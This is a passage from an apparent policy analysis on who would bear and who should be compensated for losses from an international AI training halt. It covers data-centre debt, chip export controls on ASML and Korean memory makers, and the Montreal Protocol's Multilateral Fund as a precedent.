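The owner would still keep the processor running, because that costs only $0.38 an hour and any rent above that brings in some money. Bankruptcy would give the processor a new owner but leave it on the market. Low rents could therefore last until demand caught up or the chips wore out.

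Whether rents would fall below the break-even level of $1.42 depends on how much more computing customers buy when prices fall. A training-only halt would raise the capacity available for other work by about a quarter. If customers use 1% more computing for each 1% fall in price, rents fall by 20% to $1.76, and the data centre can still repay its lenders. If they use only 0.5% more, rents fall by 36% to $1.41, and the data centre just misses its payments. If customers rented only 70% of the hours, the break-even rent would rise to $1.83.

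Suppose the halt comes after one year and rents fall to $1.00. The owner still owes $26,650 but can pay only about $4,900 a year. Discounted at the loan's interest rate, those payments over the remaining four years are worth about $15,800. The lenders lose 41% of what they are owed, and the owner loses the whole $8,000.

Many data centres have a tenant on a long lease at a fixed rent. Market rents then matter only if the tenant stops paying or the lease ends before the loan does. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a deal of this kind, worth roughly $36 billion, that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. Nobody had publicly confirmed that it had closed. A separate company would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. It would borrow by issuing $31 billion of senior notes, whose holders get paid first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes.

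If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips brought in only $21.3 billion, or 60% of the debt, the senior lenders would recover 69% of what they were owed and the junior lenders nothing. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, agreed to compensate the senior lenders for part of any fall in the chips' value, so the chip industry would bear some of the lenders' loss.

CoreWeave is the best-known cloud provider to have grown on borrowed money. Sirois (2026) noted in *CoreWeave Has the Backlog Lead, Nebius Has the Leverage Edge* that its lenders recently earned more from the business than its shareholders did. Microsoft is much safer. It had $18.6 billion of cash left after capital spending in the third quarter, and about three quarters of that spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. It could stop buying processors within months, but Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix would lose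 those sales.

### Cloud firms and hosts in other countries

European cloud firms are much smaller and depend on some of the same American customers. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, funds its expansion partly with its customers' money, so those customers would share the loss if it stopped building. Nscale, a British company, has contracts worth 3,133 times its annual revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It would get almost nothing under a rule that replaced last year's revenue, but under one that honoured signed contracts it would get an enormous sum for data centres it had not yet built.

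Japan's largest exposure is through ownership. SoftBank owns more than 10% of OpenAI, which explains why SoftBank's shares fell further than any chipmaker's on the Monday after Amodei called for a slowdown. If OpenAI lost most of its value, SoftBank's shareholders and bondholders would lose money, but few Japanese data centres would close.

South Korea has a growing data-centre industry. In 2025, Amazon and the SK Group announced a large AI data centre in Ulsan, in which Amazon planned to invest about $4 billion. South Korea could lose roughly 100 trillion won a year on memory chips under a training-only halt, and losing the whole Ulsan project would cost less than one month of that.

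The Gulf states could lose more relative to the size of their economies. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. A common industry estimate is that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion, of which $35 billion is for chips and other computing equipment. Emirati investors would have about 3% of the country's GDP at stake if they paid only for the buildings and power, and about 9% if they also bought the chips. Gulf government funds have also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

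The Gulf's bargaining position differs from Taiwan's or the Netherlands'. It makes none of the chips, so the coalition could do without it, but its cheap energy and available capital would make it an attractive place to continue training AI models outside the agreement. A Gulf government could therefore ask for compensation greater than its data centres' losses, as long as it could still get chips.

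### The United States as payer and loser

A rough estimate of the American cloud loss under a training-only halt starts with Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending. Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on computing at the third-quarter rate, perhaps two thirds of it for research and development. OpenAI brings Microsoft about $40 billion a year, part of it a share of OpenAI's revenue. If half of that $40 billion pays for research and development, the two developers' halted work accounts for about $46 billion a year. Cloud companies that resold all of this computing at rents 20% to 36% lower would lose $9 billion to $17 billion a year, and more as other customers' contracts came up for renewal.

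Minimum payments would not reduce the American loss. They would move it from Google or Amazon to Anthropic, which is also American.

A shutdown would hit the United States mainly through Nvidia, whose latest quarterly profit was about $63 billion, or about $250 billion a year at that rate. Nearly all of that comes from AI chips. The four supplier countries together would lose about $310 billion of income in the first year of a shutdown. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of Nvidia's shareholders live abroad, but they show that the United States would be one of the biggest losers as well as the country most likely to pay compensation.

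The United States could afford both, since the allies' $310 billion is about 1% of American GDP, but getting Congress to vote for the money would be difficult. Even the $80 billion that a training-only halt might cost the allies is more than the United States spent on all foreign aid in 2023. Members of Congress would also be hearing from Nvidia, Oracle, construction workers in Texas and pension funds in their own states, and few would want to defend putting a Korean memory company with an 80% profit margin ahead of them.

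The Senate is another obstacle. Because 34 of its 100 members can block a treaty, cloud and chip companies could win concessions without persuading most senators. An ally negotiating a side payment should therefore expect the American offer to shrink as domestic claims grow, even if the administration negotiates in good faith.

### Whether investors should be paid

One argument against paying cloud companies and their investors is that they knew the risk. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October 2026, six weeks after its chief executive called for slower AI development. Anyone who buys those shares can read news coverage of a possible halt. Lenders charge interest partly because borrowers sometimes fail, and CoreWeave's lenders have already collected a lot of interest.

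The prospectus is a weaker warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He also took it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If investors argue that they can't have accepted a risk the company played down, their complaint is against Anthropic, and it is hard to see why taxpayers should pay for it.

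Under American law, the government would owe data centre owners compensation if it dismantled their facilities, but not if it halted only training. The constitutional duty to pay for seized property would cover processors, since the Supreme Court applied it to movable goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A claim over a halt that left companies with their processors would be weak, because the court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. The claim would be even weaker if a cloud company could still rent out its processors for inference.

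Another argument is that the public loses less than shareholders do when share prices fall. When rents in the earlier example fall from $2.20 to $1.41, the owner loses about $6,200 a year on each processor, but the customers who rent it save the same amount. The public does lose whatever the cancelled training would have produced, but preventing that is the purpose of the halt.

Compensating investors for their losses would also be unaffordable. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported the economist Gita Gopinath's estimate that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. The loss to American households alone is about two thirds of a year's US GDP. Promising to cover even a small fraction of these losses would encourage companies to keep building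 until the halt began, because they would keep the profits if it never came.

Much of this also applies to the shareholders of SK Hynix and TSMC. They took a risk too, and most of TSMC's live outside Taiwan. The reason to pay South Korea or Taiwan is that the halt needs their governments to agree, not that their investors deserve the money. American investors don't sign treaties, although they can lobby the senators who vote on them.

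The best reply is that losses on data centre debt could spread well beyond the technology industry, as Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes in *After the AI Crash* (2026). Much of the money for data centres comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. Those funds invest on behalf of pensions, life insurers and retirement accounts. If data centres stopped repaying their loans, the funds would lose money, and banks that were afraid of further losses would lend less to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Workers at those companies would then lose their jobs. Nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs in the 2008 financial crisis.

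How likely this is depends on how much companies have borrowed. A UBS analyst quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in late 2025 put new AI-related debt at $100 billion a quarter. At that pace, companies would have borrowed $500 billion by the end of 2026. If all of it failed as badly as the data centre in the example, lenders would lose about $205 billion. American banks have more than $2 trillion of capital to absorb losses, and most of this loss would not fall on them directly. Companies such as Meta, which could repay from advertising revenue, owe much of the debt. But the pace of borrowing may have risen since 2025, and a few insurers or pension funds could have lent far more than they can afford to lose. The credit argument is plausible, but on these numbers a repeat of 2008 would take a general panic as well as the data-centre losses.

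If a panic started, the government could protect the banks and pensions without rescuing the cloud companies' shareholders. Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies or the financial firms behind them, and thinks the public should get something in return for any help, such as shares. He also proposes turning failed data centres into a public cloud. In the example, the government could buy each processor and its share of the building for $15,800, about 40% of the original cost. At that price, the lenders would recover 59% of their money and the owner would get nothing.

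Electricity customers have a better claim to compensation than shareholders, because they never chose to invest. American utilities planned to spend $1.4 trillion on power plants and lines between 2025 and 2030, partly for data centres, and they recover such costs through all their customers' bills. Nearly 30 states have approved or proposed special electricity rates for very large users, and some plan exit fees for data centres that close early. In states without such protections, households could end up paying for power lines built for data centres that have closed.

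Rescue spending and payments to allies would be needed at about the same time, because share prices and chip orders would both drop in the first months of a halt. In September 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the first version of a $700 billion financial rescue while markets were collapsing, even though the money was for American institutions. South Korea would be unwise to rely on a promise that Congress would approve its compensation during a similar crisis. It would want the American contribution in a fund before it told SK Hynix to stop deliveries.

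## Chip export controls: allies who gave up sales without compensation

Since 2019, the United States has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China their most advanced chipmaking machines. South Korea has also accepted limits on its companies' factories in China. The United States is not publicly known to have paid any of the three for these restrictions. An AI halt would need cooperation from the same suppliers, so a payer could reasonably ask why it should compensate them this time.

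### From one blocked machine to the rules of 2023

In 2018, the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials pressed the government to stop the sale, and in 2019 it blocked the shipment at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has never sold an EUV machine in China. The lost sales cost ASML little at the time, because it built only a couple of dozen of the machines a year and chipmakers elsewhere wanted them.

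In October 2022, the United States barred its own companies from supplying China's most advanced chip factories. Dutch and Japanese firms could have taken over some of the business that American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research gave up. This is the free-rider's gain from the earlier example of country C, and the US government wanted to prevent it quickly. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in late January 2023 but did not publish it.

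Japan's rules took effect that July. They require a licence to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment to most countries, and do not name China. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and cover ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. ASML had licences to keep shipping these until the end of the year, but the Dutch government withdrew part of one shortly before it expired.

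In October 2023, Washington also claimed authority over some older DUV machines because they contain American parts. A year later, the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for them. ASML could still sell them to many Chinese customers. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, pictured one of them, the NXT:1980Di, as a machine ASML was still allowed to sell to China in late 2025.

### Sales to China rose after the deal

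ASML's sales to China more than tripled in the two years after the January 2023 understanding. The figures up to 2024 come from its annual reports.

| Year | Sales to China, € billion | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 2021 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 2022 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 2023 | 7.3 | 26% |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 36% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 9.2 | 28% |
| 2026 (expected) | 8 to 9 | about 20% |

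The 2025 estimate starts from machine sales. China bought 33% of ASML's machines by value that year, down from 41% in 2024, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. ASML's *Financial performance* puts machine sales at €24.5 billion, so China's share was about €8.1 billion. Servicing probably added a little over €1 billion. The range for 2026 depends on whether China's expected 20% share applies to all sales or only to machines.

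Part of the surge was a rush to buy before the rules took effect. ASML had also filled fewer than half of its Chinese orders during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, and when chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, it sent machines to China instead. Buying continued long after the deadline because many machines were still legal to sell there. IO+ reported that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

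In the three years after 2022, ASML sold about €18 billion more in China than it would have if annual sales had stayed at their 2022 level. It might have sold even more without the controls, but a government claiming compensation on its behalf in those years would have had trouble showing a loss.

Forecasts of the loss were also poor. In July 2025, ASML predicted that China would provide around 25% of that year's revenue (Caixin, 2026), which was too low. That October, when China's share of quarterly sales had jumped to 42%, ASML warned of a significant drop in 2026 (TrendForce). The share did fall, to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Caixin, *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite*, 2026), but sales to China in euros are expected to fall by between 2% and 13% for the whole year. China's share dropped as much as it did mainly because sales everywhere else grew. South Korea's share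 alone rose from 22% to 45% in one quarter.

Tokyo Electron's experience was similar. China provided about a quarter of its sales in the year to March 2023, about 44% the next year and a little over 40% the year after, when sales to China came to roughly ¥1 trillion. The share was still close to 40% in spring 2025. Chinese orders helped the company through a slump in the year to March 2024, when its total sales fell by about 17% but its sales to China rose by about half. If China still accounts for around ¥1 trillion of the ¥3.9 trillion in sales estimated earlier for this year, Tokyo Electron could lose all its Chinese sales and still sell more than it did worldwide two years ago.

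The controls cost the allies little partly because they let suppliers keep selling so much to China. Chinese engineers have made advanced chips on DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times, and Huawei's Ascend AI processors are made this way. The process costs more and wastes more chips than EUV, so the controls have slowed China down. But an AI halt that let suppliers keep this much of their trade might not stop much training.

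### The Korean factories in China

The American export rules of October 2022 could have severely harmed Samsung and SK Hynix, which had large memory factories in China. Samsung made roughly 40% of its storage memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made a similar share of its working memory in Wuxi. Without American equipment and spare parts, those factories would have fallen behind and eventually stopped production.

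Washington gave both companies a one-year exemption and, in October 2023, made it indefinite. In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the exemption at the end of the year. It then replaced the exemption with annual licences. American officials said they intended to let the companies keep running the factories but not expand or upgrade them.

At today's memory prices, the exemptions protect output worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and they cost the American budget nothing. Their weakness for South Korea is that Washington can revoke them, unlike a cash payment already received. An indefinite promise lasted little more than two years, and a company that has to reapply every year has good reason to avoid displeasing the official who approves its licence.

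The Netherlands and Japan received another kind of exemption. American law can treat a machine made abroad as an American export if its maker used American technology or parts. In December 2024, the United States extended this foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption was valuable to the Dutch and Japanese governments because it gave them control over their own licensing, but it relieved them of a burden that the United States had created.

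### Subsidies that look like compensation

The American CHIPS Act grants are the best candidate for hidden compensation, but Washington set the amounts according to what each company would build in the United States. It awarded about $4.7 billion to Samsung, $458 million to SK Hynix and $6.6 billion to TSMC, and the American company Micron received more than Samsung. Recipients had to promise not to substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. A company that declined the money would have avoided this restriction but would still have been subject to the export controls.

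The Dutch government announced the €2.5 billion Beethoven package in March 2024, about six months after its export rules took effect. The money goes to housing, transport and technical education around Eindhoven. ASML had complained about crowded infrastructure and plans to restrict skilled migration, and ministers feared that it would expand abroad. The package was not a response to lost sales in China, where ASML's sales reached a record in 2024.

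ASML itself pays for some of the work connected to Beethoven. In its annual report, ASML (2025) says it aims to put €61.3 million into a €245 million affordable housing fund, with central government and local municipalities providing the rest. It is also helping to finance local transport partnerships worth €2.5 billion over 10 to 15 years.

The Dutch government does not appear to have compensated ASML through taxes, although that would have been an easier way to do it quietly. The country's innovation box taxes qualifying profits from research at 9% instead of 25.8%. Tax incentives, mostly this one, saved ASML about €1.1 billion in 2025, but the scheme is older than the export controls. A government trying to make up for lost exports would have increased the share of profit that qualified. That share went down when ASML and the tax authorities renewed their agreement for 2024 to 2028, so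 the saving fell from about €1.0 billion in 2023 to €0.9 billion in 2024.

Nvidia won permission to keep selling certain advanced chips to China by giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. Dutch critics quoted by IO+ see this as proof that American companies get exemptions while ASML gets restrictions.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Japan and South Korea signed at the start. The Netherlands took part as a "non-signing partner" (Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*) and signed in June 2026. The European Union joined the same month, over objections from France, which had called the pact an attempt to colonise Europe (The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*).

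Pax Silica would have been a natural place for a compensation fund. Its $250 million Pax Silica Fund is instead meant for infrastructure and critical minerals, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), and equals about nine or ten days of ASML's sales to China. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and requires neither payments nor export limits from members. When journalists asked what signatories had to do, the American official in charge mentioned information sharing and gave few other details. A researcher interviewed by Science|Business called the pact largely symbolic.

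Washington may want more from Pax Silica members than the text requires. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, under which countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. If this restriction became policy, allies in Pax Silica could find it harder to set up a halt agreement, or a fund to pay for one, without American approval.

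### The dispute over servicing

The Netherlands still faced American pressure after signing Pax Silica. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on equipment for China. If they did not, the Commerce Department could apply American licensing to their machines. The Chinese companies whose factories the bill covers include the foundry SMIC, Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

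The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold. Chinese factories have an estimated 343 of its immersion DUV machines, the main target of the 2023 Dutch rules, and need ASML's engineers, software updates and spare parts to keep them working. Servicing in China brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but up to $9 billion of ASML's total sales in China could be at risk. Supporters of the bill see restricting DUV machines as the best remaining way to hold back Chinese AI. Critics reply that Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart and learn to copy them.

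The Dutch government has fought the bill much harder than it fought the earlier limits. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump in December. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands would formally ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it passed. Neither asked for compensation. They argued that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export, and money might not remove that objection.

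Congressional negotiators were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence budget before 20 December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, then said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). He still expected enough support in Congress for tighter limits of some kind.

Other American rules now restrict computing power rather than machines. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. According to a headline on the site that published Faisal's article, American chip curbs had frozen billions of dollars in loans for Asian data centres serving ByteDance and Alibaba. The hosts and lenders of those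 data centres are in much the same position as ASML was in 2019, because they can no longer make a sale and nobody is offering to compensate them.

### Why a halt would be harder to get for free

Between 2024 and 2026, ASML's yearly sales to China are set to fall by €1 billion to €2 billion, while its sales to the rest of the world are set to rise by more than €17 billion. Most of that growth comes from customers expanding to meet demand for AI, so a halt would take it away.

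The MATCH Act gives a rough idea of how much the growth is worth in negotiations. Suppose ASML lost all of its Chinese sales, about €8.5 billion a year, including €1.2 billion of servicing. Its customers expect the shortage of chips to last until at least 2028, 金融界 reported, and ASML cannot build enough machines for all of them. If waiting customers bought half of the machines meant for China, ASML would lose:

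*1.2 + 50% × 7.3 = €4.9 billion a year*

That is 11% of its expected 2026 sales. If 30% of ASML's lost revenue would have stayed in the Netherlands, as assumed earlier, the country would lose about €1.5 billion, or just over 0.1% of GDP. The earlier estimate for a hardware cap at current output was 0.6%. So the Dutch government is already resisting a measure that would cost the country perhaps a fifth as much as a fairly mild hardware cap. The resale assumption may be too optimistic, since there is little demand elsewhere for some of the older machines that China buys, but even with no resale the loss would be only about 0.2% of GDP.

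South Korea's case is more extreme. The controls let its factories in China keep running and held back its Chinese competitors, whereas a training-only halt could cost it 4% of GDP and a shutdown 14%. The history of export controls offers no evidence that an ally will accept a loss that large without payment.

A halt might meet less resistance for its size than export controls have. Under the controls, allies give up sales for a contest between the United States and China, while under a halt both of those countries would stop training as well. The controls also expose allies to Chinese retaliation. China has tightened exports of the rare earths that ASML's suppliers need, and under decrees issued this year it can heavily punish a foreign company that backs out of a contract because of another country's sanctions. If China joined the halt, it would have no reason to punish other countries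 for doing the same.

American pressure might also work less well. It depends on what allies want from the United States, including parts, software and customers. The United States could still credibly threaten to cut off parts, because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California. But at least under a hardware shutdown, it could no longer threaten to cut off customers, because the American companies that order AI chips would already have stopped ordering them.

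Chinese chipmakers rushed to stockpile machines in 2023, and AI companies could do the same with processors and memory during the months that governments would probably spend negotiating a halt. Suppliers would then earn record profits just before their losses began. Payers could fairly deduct those profits from any compensation, but the stockpiled chips would make the halt harder to enforce.

With China inside the agreement, the United States could still lower the compensation bill, at no cost to its own budget, by dropping its objections to most DUV sales and servicing. This would matter a great deal to ASML, because a cap at current output would halve its revenue to about €23 billion a year, and its present Chinese sales, if they held up, would be more than a third of that. But it would replace only a small part of the €23 billion lost, since even in the record year of 2024 China bought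 only €1 billion to €2 billion more than it does now. Allowing EUV sales to China would bring in more, but those machines can also make AI processors.

The same concession would hurt South Korea. CXMT and YMTC could buy the equipment they need to take customers from Samsung and SK Hynix, just as a halt was pushing memory prices down. An offer that lowered the cost of bringing in the Netherlands could therefore raise the cost of bringing in South Korea.

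## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments paid other governments to close factories. The treaty phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Its first targets included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. A country that kept making CFCs would still benefit when others stopped, so the treaty had the same free-riding problem as an AI halt.

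### Why China and India held out

The Protocol gave developing countries ten years longer than rich ones to comply, because they had caused little of the damage. Under the eventual deadlines, rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. But the original text offered very little money. *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), an evaluation for the World Bank, reports that the text obliged rich countries only to help arrange aid, credit and insurance for alternatives. China and India, the largest producers in the developing world, insisted that rich countries pay all the extra costs of giving up the chemicals.

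China and India had bargaining power because of what they could produce later. Even in 1999, India used less than 3 grams of ozone-depleting chemicals per person, according to a government statement in edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. The treaty's limit for treatment as a developing country was 300 grams. But hundreds of millions of Chinese and Indian households did not yet own a refrigerator, and if they had bought ones that used CFCs, the added CFCs would have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

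At a meeting in London in June 1990, the treaty's members decided to set up the Multilateral Fund, which would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs." "Agreed" meant that a country could recover only costs that a committee had accepted. The fund would start with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. To bring in China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people, donors offered to raise the total to $240 million if they joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

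Donors mostly kept this promise. They pledged $235 million for the three years and had paid $210 million of it by late 1999, according to figures in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999).

The London amendment also tied the recipients' obligations to the money. A developing country that cannot comply because promised help has not arrived may notify the treaty's secretariat. Other members must then consider the problem, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime.

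Kelly found that by 2004 the fund had approved $1.48 billion for about 4,300 projects and activities in 134 countries. Donors' total contributions passed $4 billion in 2019. The fund now pays mainly for cutting two generations of CFC substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HCFCs damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. HFCs don't damage it, but they strongly warm the climate.

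In November 2026, members meeting in Kigali agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The total is 57% of the lowest estimate from the treaty's expert panel, which had put developing countries' needs at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The previous three-year budget, just under $1 billion, was the largest so far, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The secretariat considers the new sum adequate, and the large amount of unspent money partly supports that view. Even so, a country relying on the fund for a ten-year closure would have seen the fund's budget fall by more than a quarter from one round to the next.

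### Who pays and who decides

Developed countries pay according to the scale that sets their contributions to the United Nations, so the United States and Japan have been among the largest donors. Developing countries qualify for funding if their use of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, was below 0.3 kilograms per person before a 1999 cut-off. In 2012, 148 countries qualified (UNEP (2013)).

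An Executive Committee of seven donor countries and seven recipient countries approves the spending. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so four donors or four recipients can block any proposal. Meetings of all the treaty's members also work by consensus. UNEP reported in July 2026 that the members had never had to vote in almost 40 years. At the time, a dispute over a committee seat threatened to force their first vote.

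The recipients' veto affected what kind of help the fund gave. Some donors wanted it to make cheap loans as well as grants, so that repayments could finance other projects. The committee discussed this from the fund's early years until at least 2003 without agreeing on a general policy. Still, by 2004 the World Bank was promoting pilot projects with revolving funds, which relend repaid money. In July 2026, the committee decided to use revolving funds for energy-efficiency projects alongside its grants, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

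Donors fell behind on their payments despite the consensus on spending. By November 1999, they had paid 87% of what they had pledged for 1991 to 1998. They still owed 12% of their 1991 pledges and 18% of their 1998 pledges.

### What counts as an incremental cost

The treaty's members adopted an indicative list of costs the fund could cover. For a company that used CFCs, the list included new equipment, patents, training and the higher price of substitutes. For a company that made CFCs, it included converting the plant, building capacity to make substitutes, and "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of factories. The committee had to deduct any savings and avoid paying for the same loss twice.

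With invented numbers, suppose a refrigerator factory spends $500,000 on new equipment and $50,000 on training. The substitute costs it an extra $100,000 a year, but the new equipment saves $30,000 a year in electricity. If the fund covers two years of operating costs, the calculation is:

*incremental cost = 500,000 + 50,000 + 2 × (100,000 − 30,000) = $690,000*

The fund covered operating costs only for a two-year transition period, even though the substitute might stay more expensive for decades. It also reduced a grant if investors from developed countries owned part of the company. If such investors had owned 40% of the refrigerator factory, the grant would have fallen to $414,000.

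The committee could fund costs that were not on the original list, and it did so for government ozone offices. This flexibility helped poor countries enforce the rules, but it also made the success of a claim depend partly on negotiation.

### Buying out the CFC plants

In March 1999, the committee agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close all its CFC production capacity. That November, it agreed to pay India $82 million, also over ten years. UNEP's 1999 report confirms both totals.

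India's price took four years to negotiate. India first asked for $250 million, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). By the final meeting India was asking for $101 million and donors would offer no more than $59 million. They settled almost exactly halfway between those two figures, at less than half the World Bank's estimate.

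India had more leverage in 1990, when it could still refuse to sign the treaty. By 1999, it was a member and had to phase out CFCs by 2010, so it could threaten only to comply late or badly. It had joined on a general promise that its incremental costs would be paid, without agreeing on an amount for its factories. South Korea or Taiwan could end up in the same position if it joined an AI halt on a promise of fair compensation without first settling the amount.

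However, India also helped set the price. The group that worked out both agreements consisted of Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy and the United States. India was vice-chair of the full committee that approved its payment and chaired it the following year, as its government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament.

China made 50,351 tonnes of CFCs in 1997 and received about $2.98 per kilogram of that yearly output. India made up to 22,588 tonnes in 1999 and received about $3.63 per kilogram, 22% more. Indian commentators considered this a success, but India's payment also covered the eventual closure of HCFC capacity, for which China later negotiated a separate deal.

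UNEP's report does not divide either total into lost profit, redundancy pay and demolition. A plant with invented figures shows how such a price could arise. It makes 1,000 tonnes a year at a profit of 50 cents a kilogram, or $500,000 a year, and would have lasted another eight years. At a discount rate of 10%, the lost profit is worth $2.67 million today. Redundancy pay and demolition add $300,000, and selling the scrap brings in $150,000:

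*closure price = 2.67 + 0.30 − 0.15 = $2.82 million, or $2.82 per kilogram of yearly output*

If the same plant had only three years left, its lost profit would be worth $1.24 million. The owner therefore has a strong reason to exaggerate how long an old plant would have kept running. Paying for the plant's remaining value as well as its lost profit would count part of the loss twice.

The Fund paid both countries in installments. India was to receive $12 million immediately, $22 million over the next two years, and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. In return, its four producers had to keep their combined output below a ceiling that fell each year. Auditors could check reported production against purchases of raw materials, since each tonne of CFCs requires a fairly predictable amount.

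China's payments also depended on results. In the wider programme that included the CFC closures, the World Bank invited companies to bid each year and chose those that would eliminate the chemicals at the lowest cost per kilogram (World Bank, 2014). Bidding reduces the advantage companies have from knowing their own costs. Bidding would work less well for HBM, because South Korea has only two producers and a severe halt would affect both.

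China closed its last large CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline. Pick-upau's *A contribution to avert* reproduces an announcement that 31 factories making CFCs or halons had shut by then. The World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, the official record of the programme, lists production as zero apart from permitted essential uses. In 2013, the bank rated the risk to this result as negligible.

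### The CFC-11 that came back

In the same year, monitoring stations began to detect signs of new emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. Scientists reported the increase in 2018, and later measurements traced more than half of it to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, identified eight companies in four provinces that were using CFC-11 in insulating foam, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*.

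Small illegal producers, rather than secretly reopened large plants, were supplying foam makers who found CFC-11 cheaper than the legal alternatives. Payments to the old producers could not prevent this, because new producers could enter the market with simple equipment. China cracked down, and by 2021 atmospheric levels were falling again as expected. But EIA (2021) noted that nobody knew exactly how much CFC-11 had escaped or how much remained in foam.

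Advanced chip production would be much harder to restart in secret than production of ozone-depleting chemicals, because it requires ASML's lithography machines, cleanrooms and thousands of specialists. A stock of finished processors would be easier to hide, and it would leave no trace in the atmosphere. Atmospheric measurements gave the ozone treaty an independent check on official production figures, while an AI halt would have to rely on inspections, chip tracking and intelligence.

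The last instalments for CFC closures were due in 2009, several years before the illegal production appeared, so donors had nothing left to withhold. Payers in an AI halt could defer part of the compensation to later years, but the supplier country would then depend on future governments to pay it.

### Producing more in order to be paid

A separate climate scheme, the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, created a worse incentive. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they can burn. The scheme let factories in developing countries earn carbon credits for burning HFC-23 and sell the credits to companies in rich countries.

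Making a tonne of HCFC-22 could produce about 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as waste. The scheme counted each kilogram as 11.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory could earn 351 credits by burning the waste. At $10 a credit, it would receive $3,510, roughly twice what the tonne of refrigerant sold for, while burning the gas cost less than $1 a credit.

The scheme's designers had foreseen part of the problem, so they admitted only existing factories and set limits based on past production. But some factories produced more HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant when they could earn credits for it than when they could not. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

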